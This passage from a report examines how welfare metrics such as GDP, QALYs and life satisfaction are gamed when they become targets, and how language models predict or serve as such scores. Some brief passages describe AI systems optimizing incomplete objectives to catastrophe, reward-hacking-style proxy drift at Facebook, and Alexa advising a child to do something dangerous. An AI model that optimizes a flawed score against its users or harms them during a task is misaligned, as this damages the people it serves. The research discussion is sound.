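El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a system that recommends content to a user. The designers' estimate of user satisfaction correlates at 0.8 with true satisfaction but underestimates how much past recommendations change what the user asks for. Of 100,000 versions of the system, the one with the highest estimated satisfaction, 61,099, has a true satisfaction of 986. The highest true satisfaction among all versions is 56,539. The simulation shows that such a collapse is possible but not that it is common, because the satisfaction formula gives enormous rewards for near-perfect matches, which makes large errors likely.

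### When a score omits something

Welfare metrics contain errors, and they also leave out whole goods, as GDP leaves out leisure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about such omissions.

A small version of their model has two goods, output $x$ and clean air $y$. Welfare is $x + y$, and limited resources require $x^2 + y^2 \le 100$. A government that targets only output moves the country along this limit:

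| Output | Clean air | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

At first the target helps, because the country had too little output. Then the loss of clean air outweighs the gain in output, and the country ends up worse off than when it started. If air quality could fall further, and each loss freed resources for more output, welfare would keep falling too.

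The general theorem covers cases where people value many goods and the score includes only some of them. Maximizing the score for long enough pushes welfare below any given level, whichever goods the score includes. The theorem assumes that more of each good is better, that the goods compete for fixed resources, and that pushing far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. It also assumes that an omitted good can fall very low and that someone keeps maximizing the same score to the end.

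Real economies satisfy some of these assumptions better than others. New technology can increase output and make the air cleaner at the same time, relaxing a limit that the theorem treats as fixed. Voters also tend to remove a government before the air becomes unbreathable. The theorem therefore predicts poorly what happens when a finance ministry targets GDP, but it is a good reason not to assume that pursuing a target further will help just because it helped at first.

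Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to hold the omitted goods constant, for example by allowing only growth that doesn't make the air worse, but this requires knowing what the score omits. The other is to keep revising the score so that it covers the goods people care about most at the time. That works if the optimizer doesn't waste resources and the world changes slowly compared with the revisions. Several of the UN group's indicators are two to four years late, so optimization could continue in the wrong direction for years before the score is revised.

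*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that, like welfare metrics, judge only outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective of this kind causes a catastrophe, although an agent acting at random would be harmless. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces good results, but the right amount is hard to find. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the point where optimization starts to do harm in advance without a mathematical description of how the score differs from the goal, and no such description exists for welfare scores.

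### Growth seen from space

Governments have had a reason to overstate GDP growth for decades, because they calculate their own figures and growth makes them look competent. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares official growth with satellite images of lights at night, which brighten as an economy grows and are hard to fake. The study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute.

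For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, so one that grew 2% a year would report 2.7%. After 20 years, its economy would appear about 15% larger than it was.

The estimate assumes that honest autocracies would show the same relationship between light and output as democracies. An autocracy whose growth came from industries that emit unusually little light would look dishonest even if it were not. But the gap remains after accounting for many differences between countries, and it is larger when governments have more reason to overstate growth. In an earlier draft, Martinez found this pattern in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country stopped qualifying for foreign aid, when its government no longer gained from looking poor.

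The exaggeration also appears in the figures that outsiders can't check. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez says that autocracies inflate public investment and government consumption but not international trade, for which trading partners have their own records. Differences in lighting are unlikely to produce that pattern. The errors are large enough to change which countries rank as the fastest growing. By official figures, only 5 of the top 20 in the period were democracies, compared with 10 after the correction.

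### Chinese growth targets

China evaluates individual officials partly on whether they meet GDP growth targets. The central government announces a national target each year, provinces usually set theirs higher, and cities often go higher still, according to SCCEI's *How China's GDP Targets Shape Its Economy*. Local leaders control the staff and budgets of the offices that calculate local GDP.

If nobody managed the figures, about as many places would narrowly miss their growth targets as narrowly meet them. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *GDP management to meet or beat growth targets*, found that narrowly meeting the target was about five times as common as narrowly missing it among prefectures, and four times as common among provinces. The economist Kefan Chen finds similar bunching and reports that officials who meet their targets are promoted about 1.5 years earlier. Chen argues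 that these incentives also produce real growth, so honest effort could explain some of the pattern. But effort alone is unlikely to explain such a sharp break, because officials can't control growth to a fraction of a percentage point.

From the mid-2000s, the GDPs of China's provinces added up to about 5% more than national GDP, according to Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*. The national statistics bureau knew that local figures were too high and adjusted them. Using tax records, the study finds that these adjustments were roughly right until 2007–8 but too small afterwards. It estimates that annual growth from 2010 to 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points below the official rate, which would make the economy in 2016 about 10% smaller than reported.

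Nian (2023), in *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation*, lists ways local leaders could raise the figures: telling the statistics office to make up numbers, getting firms to overstate their income, and counting firms' branches elsewhere as local. *GDP growth and earnings management* finds that companies in slow-growing provinces were more likely to inflate revenue and produce more than they could sell, adding up to about 0.5% of GDP. These errors favour bad options, which is when selecting by score is most dangerous. *Bureaucrats, Tournament Competition, and Performance Manipulation* reports that exaggeration grew over a city leader's first term, peaked in its last year and improved the leader's chances of promotion.

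Other officials met their targets by building things. Conversable Economist's *A China Problem When Local Officials Become Designated Entrepreneurs* (2025) describes research finding that local government debt grew between 2011 and 2019 by an amount equal to 14% of national GDP. Much of the money went into infrastructure, whether or not anyone needed it, and the revenue of listed companies did not grow to match. GDP is supposed to include construction, so the figures correctly included this spending, but they were a bad guide to whether the output was worth having.

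### Inspectors whom the mayor can't dismiss

A 2009 reform showed that outside checks can reduce falsification. The national statistics bureau already had survey teams collecting data on prices and harvests in 40% of counties, and the reform had them look for manipulated figures as well. The teams reported to the national bureau, which also paid them, so local leaders had little influence over them.

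Nian compared counties with and without teams before and after the reform, again using nighttime lights to estimate true growth. Exaggeration fell by 0.58 percentage points more in counties with teams, or about 5% of the growth they reported. The two groups had followed the same trend until 2009, so the reform probably caused the difference. Most of the teams grew out of survey teams that the government had assigned to counties at random in 1984, and an analysis based on that assignment gave similar results.

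The inspections seem to have worked by deterrence, since leaders behaved differently without being replaced. Suppose an official gains 10 points of career advantage by inflating growth, and faces a 20% chance of a 60-point punishment. The expected punishment is 12 points, which is enough to deter this official but not a more ambitious one who would gain 20. Nian did find smaller effects among leaders with more to gain from promotion, and also where weak institutions made it easier to influence the inspectors.

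After the reform, local governments put more emphasis on attracting business, more firms opened, and residents' trust in officials rose. The teams had made the GDP figures more accurate, but GDP was still the target, and emphasis on social welfare did not change.

Reducing the pressure on officials helped too. Gong, Shen and Chen (2025), in *Target-based GDP manipulation*, find that manipulation to meet targets has declined in China, and credit softer targets and a lower weight on economic performance in officials' evaluations. Publicity may also help. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) finds less manipulation in Chinese cities where social media articles disclosed specific economic figures, but not where articles about GDP omitted them. Honest governments may be more willing to publish details, so this is weaker evidence than the reform.

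### Who paid for the analysis

Companies have a commercial reason to want a low cost per QALY for their treatments, because sales can depend on it. In *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (2022), Feng Xie and Ting Zhou examined 8,192 analyses published since 1976, using a registry at Tufts Medical Center. Industry had paid for about 30% of them. Compared with the rest, the industry-sponsored analyses had about twice the odds of putting a treatment below $50,000 per QALY and more than three times the odds of putting it below $150,000. Among analyses in which the treatment brought more health at a higher cost, the sponsored ones reported a cost per QALY about a third lower, after adjusting for factors such as the disease and the type of treatment.

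An earlier review of 494 studies, *Bias in published cost effectiveness studies* (2006) by Chaim Bell and colleagues, found a similar pattern. Industry-funded studies had roughly three times the odds of reporting a result below $50,000 per QALY.

A one-third difference in cost per QALY is enough to change decisions. If an independent analysis put a treatment at £48,000 per QALY, a figure one third lower would be £32,000, within NICE's current range.

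This doesn't prove that sponsors distort their analyses. Companies may pay mainly for studies of drugs they already expect to be good value, or leave disappointing results unpublished. Either would make sponsored figures look better even if every calculation were sound. In 2005, Alec Miners and colleagues compared estimates that companies and independent academic groups had submitted to NICE for the same treatments, and found that the companies' figures were significantly lower. Choosing which drugs to study can't explain that difference, though both sides had to make assumptions that reasonable people could dispute.

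NICE now normally asks an independent group to review a company's model and test its assumptions. In the earlier example, a reviewer would ask why the company expects the benefit to last ten years, and show the committee that the drug costs £60,000 per QALY if the benefit lasts five. This works because the reviewers are paid whether or not NICE recommends the drug, and can change one assumption at a time to see how the cost per QALY changes.

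Companies can also raise their prices to meet a public limit, and review can't prevent this because every figure in a submission could be correct. If a treatment really produces 2 QALYs and the health service will pay £35,000 for each, the company can charge up to £70,000 more than current care costs, even if it would have accepted £20,000 more.

### When satisfaction becomes a target

Life satisfaction has a cleaner record than GDP or QALYs, largely because so little has depended on it. The UK Treasury accepts WELLBYs as evidence when departments propose spending, but no major government appears to promote officials or set budgets by average life satisfaction. The lack of scandals is therefore weak evidence that the measure would stay accurate if it became a target.

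Satisfaction scores for services have had higher stakes. In 2008 a recording emerged of staff at Kingston University in London telling psychology students to give good ratings in a national survey, because a poor ranking would make their degrees less valuable to employers. The funding council removed the department's results from that year's survey. The students had a reason to give high ratings even if the teaching was bad. Residents could similarly have a reason to report low life satisfaction if the government sent extra money to unhappy regions.

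People can also raise satisfaction by giving others what they like now at the expense of what helps them later. Scott Carrell and James West studied the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to teachers and gives everyone in a course the same exam. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010), they found that teachers whose students did well in an introductory course tended to get better evaluations, but those students then did worse in advanced courses. A university that promoted teachers based on their evaluations would reward some of the wrong ones, even if every student answered honestly.

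Patient satisfaction scores are a more worrying but less certain example. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton et al., 2012) followed almost 52,000 American adults. The patients most satisfied with their doctors spent about 9% more on health care than the least satisfied and were 26% more likely to die during the study, after adjustment for their health at the start. This shows that higher satisfaction can accompany worse health outcomes, but not that pleasing patients raises their risk of death, because seriously ill patients may see more of their doctors and value them more.

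In the United States, Medicare began tying part of hospitals' payments to patient surveys in 2012. Some doctors complained that the survey's questions about pain control pressured them to prescribe addictive opioids. Officials knew of no study that confirmed this, but they removed the pain questions from the payment formula starting in 2018. They kept asking patients about pain without tying payments to the answers, which is a sensible way to keep a useful measure when it's unclear whether using it as a target does harm.

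A government under pressure to raise life satisfaction could, even more simply, change the survey. If the survey had always opened with politics questions like Gallup's, moving them to the end could raise scores enough to look like a national recovery. An independent statistics office can prevent this by keeping the questionnaire fixed, but it can't stop a local programme from coaching participants before the interview. Evaluators could guard against coaching by also measuring outcomes that are harder to coach, such as whether participants later find work or go to hospital.

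*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes new measures of human flourishing. It expects people to game them and recommends audits, independent control and changing the indicators from time to time. Changing the indicators makes gaming harder because nobody knows which ones to aim for. But a health service that keeps changing its score will find it harder to show patients that it treats similar cases alike.

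## Estimating welfare scores with language models

Even if nobody games a welfare score, using it to grade advice as soon as it is given requires a forecast of the advice's effects. Economists make such forecasts with trials and models that take months or years. A language model can make one in seconds, so if its forecasts were good enough, they would provide welfare scores quickly enough for AI training.

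### A wellbeing score for any sentence

An early attempt was *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the ETHICS collection of moral scenarios. For one part of it, crowd workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person involved, from the viewpoint of a typical American. In one pair, someone eats an apple in one scenario and a laundry detergent capsule in the other, each time expecting it to be sweet and finding it sour. Other workers then ranked the same scenarios, and the researchers discarded those that caused substantial disagreement, which left about 23,000 pairs.

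The researchers trained language models to give each scenario $s$ a number $U(s)$, so that the probability of people ranking $s_1$ above $s_2$ is

$$P(s_1 \succ s_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(s_1)-U(s_2))}}$$

Only differences between scores matter here. Adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction, so zero is not a neutral point, and a negative score does not by itself mean that a situation is bad.

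Hendrycks and colleagues also tried one of the models on a trolley problem, in which a train is heading towards three people and a lever would divert it towards one. "I pull the lever" scored −4.6 and "I don't pull the lever" scored −7.9. By the formula, a difference of 3.3 means a 96% chance that a rater would call pulling the lever the more pleasant scenario. They describe this result as consistent with utilitarianism.

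But the raters judged how pleasant each scenario was for the person in it, here the person at the lever. At best, the score predicts that people would feel less bad if they pulled it. It doesn't add up the welfare of the four people on the tracks, and someone who refuses to kill one person to save three isn't claiming that refusing is pleasant. The training data also excluded ambiguous dilemmas, so the model was extrapolating from much easier cases.

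A difference of 3.3 is also no larger than some obvious mistakes the model made. Winning $101,000 scored 14.9 and winning $101,101 scored 11.5, a difference of 3.4 in the wrong direction. The model ranked about 80% of ordinary test pairs correctly and 63% of a harder set, where random guessing would get 50%.

Such a score might still work as a safety filter. *Happiness*, a section of an online AI safety textbook, describes how Amazon's voice assistant Alexa once told a ten-year-old girl to touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a charger. In the textbook's hypothetical example, a wellbeing function scores this at −6, and an "artificial conscience" penalises any action that scores below a threshold. A filter only has to recognise outcomes that nearly everyone would find terrible, so confusing two lottery wins would do no harm. But whoever chose the threshold would also be settling the trolley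 problem, perhaps without noticing. A threshold of −5 would penalise leaving the lever alone and allow pulling it, while a threshold of −4 would penalise both.

### Guessing how satisfied 64,000 people are

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on life satisfaction, one of the three welfare metrics. The study used data on 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes and living conditions. The researchers described each person's age, education, income, health, sense of freedom and other characteristics to the models, and asked how satisfied that person was with life.

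The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. Their estimates were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average. Two simple regressions, which learned a weight for each characteristic from 80% of the sample and predicted scores for the rest, were off by 1.37 points.

The comparison favours the regressions, because they were fitted to about 51,000 real answers and the language models were given none. The researchers also asked the models for a number from 0 to 10, while the survey used 1 to 10, which may have added to the models' error. Still, regression costs almost nothing to run, so anyone who already had survey data would have had little reason to use these models instead.

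An estimate for a policy can still be good when the error for one person is 1.6 points. If the errors were random, they would mostly cancel out across the 500 pensioners in the befriending scheme, and the average would typically be wrong by less than 0.1 points. But the study found several errors that go in the same direction for everyone, and these don't cancel out.

All four models gave too little weight to income and to how free people felt. Three gave too much weight to education, and the models overestimated the harm from unemployment and poor health. They also understated the differences between countries. Among people with similar characteristics, average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the US level to 1.0 above it, but the models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point of the US level. They underestimated satisfaction in Mexico and Colombia and overestimated it in Ethiopia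 and Zimbabwe.

A grader with these biases would tend to undervalue cash grants and overvalue university places. The bias against cash would be worst in poor countries, because the models predicted that satisfaction rises with income at nearly the same rate everywhere, while in the survey it rises faster in less developed countries.

### Unicorn voices and dinosaur companions

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models judge unfamiliar things by how similar their wording is to something familiar. They tested this with invented variables that could not have appeared in real research on satisfaction. They had an AI system write fake papers reporting, for example, that people who listen to unicorn voices are more satisfied with life and that people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. They gave the models these papers and asked them to predict the satisfaction of people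 who did one of these things, or something in between that no paper mentioned, such as befriending creatures that speak in riddles.

For GPT, Gemma and Llama, predicted satisfaction changed gradually as the wording moved from unicorn voices towards dinosaur companions. The gradient reversed when the fake papers reversed the two findings. Papers on unrelated topics produced no gradient. Claude's predictions moved in the same direction, but too little to distinguish from chance.

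The researchers conclude that the models treat similar wording as similar meaning. That is plausible, but the test can't show that the models were wrong, because there is no fact about how riddling creatures affect satisfaction. A person who believed the papers might also guess that similar activities have similar effects. Relying on similar wording causes errors when similarly described circumstances have different effects. For example, "unemployed" and "retired" both describe people without a job, but losing a job and retiring can affect satisfaction very differently.

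When the researchers told Claude that average life satisfaction is lower in sub-Saharan Africa than in most other regions, its errors for four countries there fell substantially but did not disappear. Its predictions for Latin America and other regions also changed, even though the added sentence was not about them, so correcting one known bias can create others.

### What newer models get right

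Developers have since replaced all four models. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) ran a similar exercise in September 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The sample was 93,901 people in 66 countries.

In unadjusted figures, the new models don't seem to underestimate the link with income. Among the survey's respondents, satisfaction rises by 0.22 points for each step up a ten-step income scale, and the models' predictions rose by 0.24 to 0.28. The 2025 figures were adjusted for health, education and other characteristics, so the comparison doesn't show that the earlier bias has gone. Powdthavee doesn't report average errors, so we can't tell whether the new models would beat regression. Three of the six models ran with reasoning switched off, so the results may understate what current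 models can do.

The predictions varied much less than real answers, with a spread 24% to 60% smaller within income groups. This is partly because the models give one best guess per person. If half the people who fit a description would answer 5 and half would answer 9, a guess of 7 for everyone is reasonable, but the variation disappears. Regression has the same problem. The lost variation matters most for finding people in distress, and the models often misjudged how many people answer 3 or lower.

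Powdthavee also changed only the stated income in 2,000 people's descriptions, and Claude Sonnet 5's predictions rose by 0.154 points per income step. This test is closer to what a grader of advice needs, because it estimates the effect of a change. But the survey has no correct answer to compare the estimate with, because it covers people with different incomes and doesn't record how the same people would answer if only their incomes rose.

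### Predicting a score and predicting a change

Suppose a lonely pensioner's satisfaction would be 5.0 without the befriending scheme and 5.3 with it:

| | Without the scheme | With the scheme | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True satisfaction | 5.0 | 5.3 | +0.3 |
| Predictor A | 7.0 | 7.3 | +0.3 |
| Predictor B | 5.2 | 5.1 | −0.1 |

Predictor B is ten times as accurate as predictor A about the pensioner's satisfaction, but it wrongly implies that the scheme does harm. Predictor A is wrong by two points both times and gets the benefit exactly right. If $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the true scores without and with the scheme, and $e_0$ and $e_1$ are the errors in predicting them, then

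$$\text{predicted change} = (y_1 - y_0) + (e_1 - e_0)$$

An error that is the same in both cases cancels out. Studies that compare predictions with survey answers measure the size of $e_0$ or $e_1$, but grading advice requires knowing the difference between them.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) measured how accurately language models predict individual answers and treatment effects in the same data. In the experiment, 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages about climate change or none, and three fairly old models predicted their beliefs, support for policies and actions. The models' errors about individual answers were only 1.07 times as large as those of regressions trained on human answers. Their errors about the effects of the messages were 2.10 times as large as the regressions' errors, about 9 points compared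 with 4 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Making the simulated answers more realistic often made the estimated effects less accurate. When Li and Ji gave the models examples of how similar people had answered, errors in individual answers fell to their lowest level for all three models, but errors in the estimated effects rose in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in estimated effects on people's actions rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A different prompt, which asked the models to reason through a psychological theory, improved the estimated effects in 8 of the 9 combinations, but a developer who chose the prompt with the most realistic answers would have rejected it.

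Other evidence is more encouraging. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments with 469 effects. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, even for studies published after the model's training data ended, and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. The correlation was 0.85 in an earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues).

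However, GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects. If it doubled every effect, the ranking of policies with equal costs would stay the same, but a decision that compares benefits with costs could change. The befriending scheme's estimated benefit is only slightly above its cost, so a 12% overestimate would be enough to get it approved when it isn't worth the money. These experiments also mostly concern how people respond to a survey, whereas a job abroad or a course of therapy can affect someone's life for years.

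Personal advice is harder still, because it depends on how an effect differs between people. According to *The AI interviewer*, one study found that GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments, but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. A model may correctly predict that moving abroad makes people lonelier on average, but fail to predict whether it would do so for someone whose sister already lives there.

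More information about the person should help. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* mentions simulations of 1,052 people, each based on a two-hour interview. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. That is impressive, but the test didn't measure whether the simulations could predict how a person's answers would change if they took the advice.

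### Two layers of error

A predicted welfare score contains the metric's errors as well as the predictor's. Even a perfect forecast of someone's life satisfaction would miss any part of their welfare that life satisfaction doesn't measure.

In the earlier example of 1,000 charities, the true effects and the errors in the estimates both had a standard deviation of 10, so half of a charity's lead over the average was real. Suppose a language model now predicts those estimates, with an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 10. The real share falls to

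$$\frac{10^2}{10^2+10^2+10^2} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The highest score rises from about 66 to 76 WELLBYs per $1,000, while the expected true effect of the charity with that score falls from 43 to 39. A donor who saw only the scores would think the language model had found a better charity.

### Rebuilding a cost-effectiveness model

In health, a language model can write code that calculates a result instead of guessing it. Hawkins, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing cost-effectiveness models to life*, gave ChatGPT 5 a 2008 paper on the antidepressant venlafaxine and asked for code that reproduced its cost-effectiveness model. The code ran without changes, but its results didn't match the published ones. ChatGPT then identified three inputs that the paper had not fully reported: the relapse rate on placebo, background mortality and the price of the drug. It offered to work out plausible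 values from the published results, and with those values the results matched. The researchers checked the model by inspecting the code and replicating it independently.

This saves a lot of work, but the match is weak evidence that the missing values are right, because ChatGPT chose those values to produce the match. Suppose a paper reports only a cost of £30,000 per QALY. An extra cost of £60,000 for 2 QALYs would fit, and so would £45,000 for 1.5 QALYs. If the drug then costs £15,000 more in another country, the first version gives £37,500 per QALY and the second gives £40,000. Hawkins and colleagues hope to make it easier to adapt old models to new countries, so the choice between such versions could matter. Three of the four researchers work for the drug company Viatris.

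Reviewers can at least test the assumptions in code, as they do with companies' submissions to NICE, but not those behind a bare prediction. In *ELEVATE-GenAI*, a set of reporting guidelines from an ISPOR working group, Fleurence, Dawoud and colleagues (2025) report that researchers already use language models for economic modelling, including to estimate inputs. They ask researchers to check for invented facts and to record the model version, prompts and settings, since a later version may give different results. These precautions are sensible, but documenting a guess about how long a benefit lasts doesn't make it more accurate.

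### Which services would add the most years?

Two studies from 2026 examine what language models prioritise when they give medical advice. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2017 survey of 137 American doctors. The doctors read about two patients with several risk factors, such as smoking, obesity and high blood pressure, and rated how likely they would be to discuss each of 12 or 13 preventive services. In one version they had a 40-minute visit, and in the other they had only five minutes for prevention. The survey's creators also estimated how many years of life each service would add for each patient. The ratings can therefore be compared with a welfare score, though one that ignores quality of life.

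Seven models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, answered the same survey. Their rankings were close to the doctors', with an average correlation of 0.83, and differed most on services that the doctors disagreed about. One of these was advice on diet, exercise or weight, which 38% of doctors gave a high priority, compared with 8.8% of the models' simulated doctors. Such advice can add a lot to life expectancy, so the models exaggerated doctors' existing tendency to undervalue it.

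Part of the resemblance comes from instructing each model to answer as a doctor of a certain age, sex and specialty in May 2017, so the comparison tests how well a model imitates doctors, not whether it can find the best plan.

Several models beat the doctors on life-years gained per service chosen, though none reached the maximum possible. But this measure favors choosing fewer services. In an example from the study's instructions, five services add 0.80, 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.10 years. Choosing the top two gives an average of 0.55 years and a total of 1.10, while choosing the top four lowers the average to 0.40 but raises the total to 1.60. If the doctor has time for all four, choosing them is better for the patient despite the lower average.

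GPT-4.1-mini had the weakest correlation with the doctors' ratings, 0.48, for the second patient's short visit, but it was among the best performers on life-years in that scenario, with 2.43 per service. One case is weak evidence, but it illustrates why agreement with experts and a high welfare score are different tests. When Avnat and colleagues asked the models to improve the doctors' ratings, only 11% of the combinations of model, prompt and scenario produced a significant gain in life-years per service.

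### Whose wishes count, and how much?

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) studied decisions that life expectancy can't settle. They wrote 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or letting them go home. Doctors helped label whether each option promoted or violated four values: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Twelve models answered each case ten times, and 25 US doctors answered each case once.

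The researchers then estimated how much weight each respondent's choices implied for each value. If $p$ is the probability of choosing the first option, and $\Delta_v$ is how much better that option does on value $v$, the weights $w_v$ are those that best fit

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_v w_v\,\Delta_v$$

With weights rescaled to add up to 100%, the doctors as a group gave autonomy 43.7%. Eight of the models gave it a weight within the range of individual doctors. The other four, GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, gave it only 6.1% to 12.8%.

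The exact percentages depend partly on which doctors labelled the cases. When other doctors relabelled them, the order of the four values stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 models, although the models furthest from the doctors mostly stayed the furthest. The doctors were also volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals. Even so, a model that predicted QALYs perfectly could give some patients advice that their doctors would reject, because a QALY score gives no weight to a patient's refusal.

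In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of the doctors' votes. But in 82% of cases, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten, and its answers varied no more when the doctors were divided than when they agreed. So a patient who asks one model the same question repeatedly can't tell from its answers whether doctors disagree.

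## Training and testing AI advice against welfare scores

Developers could make wellbeing an explicit goal of their AI systems instead of forecasting it, and measure whether users end up better off. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, which differ in what they would measure and in whether a single score should decide anything.

### Proposals to make wellbeing an objective

In 2020 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published IEEE 7010, a voluntary standard for assessing how AI products affect wellbeing. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020) explain the procedure in *IEEE 7010*. A company asks users and other affected people what benefits and harms they expect, then chooses indicators from twelve domains, including health, work, community, the environment and satisfaction with life. It collects data from users and from similar non-users, before and after the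 users start using the product.

If users' average life satisfaction rises from 7.0 to 7.2 while non-users' rises from 7.0 to 7.1, the product is credited with the 0.1-point difference. But if lonely people are more likely to sign up for a chatbot, their scores might have changed differently from non-users' even without it. Schiff and colleagues concede that it is hard to link a change in wellbeing to one product, and they knew of no case studies when the standard came out. The result is also a dashboard, so it often can't rank two versions of a product.

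In *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, Stray (2020) proposes including a well-being metric in an AI system's objective. A company would identify the community its system affects, choose a metric with that community's members, and use it to judge managers and steer the algorithm. For example, an online shop could favour products with a small carbon footprint, and a news service could show readers a wider range of views. Stray warns that exposure to opposing opinions sometimes increases polarization, so the news service would also have to measure the effect on its readers.

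In the most recent proposal, *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, argue that AI should support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They would track users' mood, loneliness, autonomy, skills and resilience over time. They would judge a tutoring system by whether students could later solve problems without it or came to depend on it.

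However, Laukkonen and colleagues reject treating wellbeing as a single objective to maximize, because they think people should decide for themselves what a good life is. On this view, an AI should help someone go abroad if she cares more about her work there than about her own satisfaction. This avoids the main objection to scoring the AI's advice by life satisfaction, but it leaves the trainer without a common score.

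All these proposals face a timing problem. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) point out in *Positive AI* that wellbeing changes slowly, while developers optimize AI systems quickly. A video service can learn within days whether a new algorithm keeps people watching, but may need months to learn whether their lives have improved. This makes it tempting to optimize something that can be measured sooner.

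### From wellbeing to comments at Facebook

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that stronger relationships improve people's wellbeing and happiness. He told product teams to focus on "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content. The company's researchers had argued that people can benefit from talking with friends online but may feel worse after passively scrolling.

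Stray reconstructs how Facebook turned this idea into a score. The company asked a panel of thousands of users which content they had found most meaningful. It then built a model to predict which posts a person might want to discuss with friends, and showed those posts higher up. Its target had moved from wellbeing to relationships, then to interactions that people called meaningful, and finally to predicted interactions. If each of these correlated at 0.7 with the one before and the errors were unrelated, the final score would correlate with wellbeing at only 0.7³, or about 0.34.

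The final score was a prediction of engagement, and a bitter argument under a post produces comments just as a friendly conversation does. The survey might have helped Facebook tell them apart, but the company published little about how it used the answers and no evaluation of whether users' wellbeing improved.

Facebook estimated that changes to its video recommendations reduced time on the site by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. Its willingness to accept that loss suggests that it took the new goal seriously, though people can spend less time on a site without being any happier. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* notes that three years later the Facebook Files, news reports based on internal documents, showed that social media still harmed users in many ways. A company that counts interactions can easily miss such harm, though the reports don't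 prove that the new metric caused it.

YouTube's experience shows how much the timing of a measurement can matter. It had maximized watch time on the theory that people who watch for longer are happier, but in 2015 it began adding survey answers about satisfaction. When it stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, watch time for the affected group was down by half a percent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than before. A team judging by watch time alone after three weeks would have brought the videos back.

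### Teaching a planner to set taxes

Simulation avoids the wait for real-world results. It also lets a program try hundreds of tax systems, which a government couldn't do with its citizens. The program sets tax rates for simulated workers, lets them adjust how much they work, calculates a welfare score and tries other rates. Over many rounds, it learns which rates give the highest score.

Suppose there are two workers, who would earn £10,000 and £90,000 without taxes. At a tax rate of $t$, each works less and earns only $1-t$ times as much, and the government divides the revenue equally between them. In thousands of pounds, the poorer worker's final income is

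$$10(1-t)^2 + 50\,t(1-t)$$

The first term is what this worker keeps after tax, and the second is half the revenue.

| Tax rate | Total output | Poorer worker's income | Richer worker's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £100,000 | £10,000 | £90,000 |
| 20% | £80,000 | £14,400 | £65,600 |
| 37.5% | £62,500 | £15,600 | £46,900 |
| 60% | £40,000 | £13,600 | £26,400 |

A planner that maximizes output, as measured by GDP, will set no tax, while one that maximizes the poorer worker's income will set a tax of 37.5%. Both solutions are correct for their objectives, and running the simulation for longer would not show which objective the government should choose.

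The best-known system of this kind is the AI Economist, which Zheng and colleagues presented in 2022. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes its main experiment, in which four simulated workers gathered materials, traded and built. The workers and the planner that set their taxes both learned by reinforcement learning. Training both at once is unstable, because the best tax depends on how people work, which in turn depends on the tax. The researchers therefore let the workers adapt to random taxes first and added the planner later.

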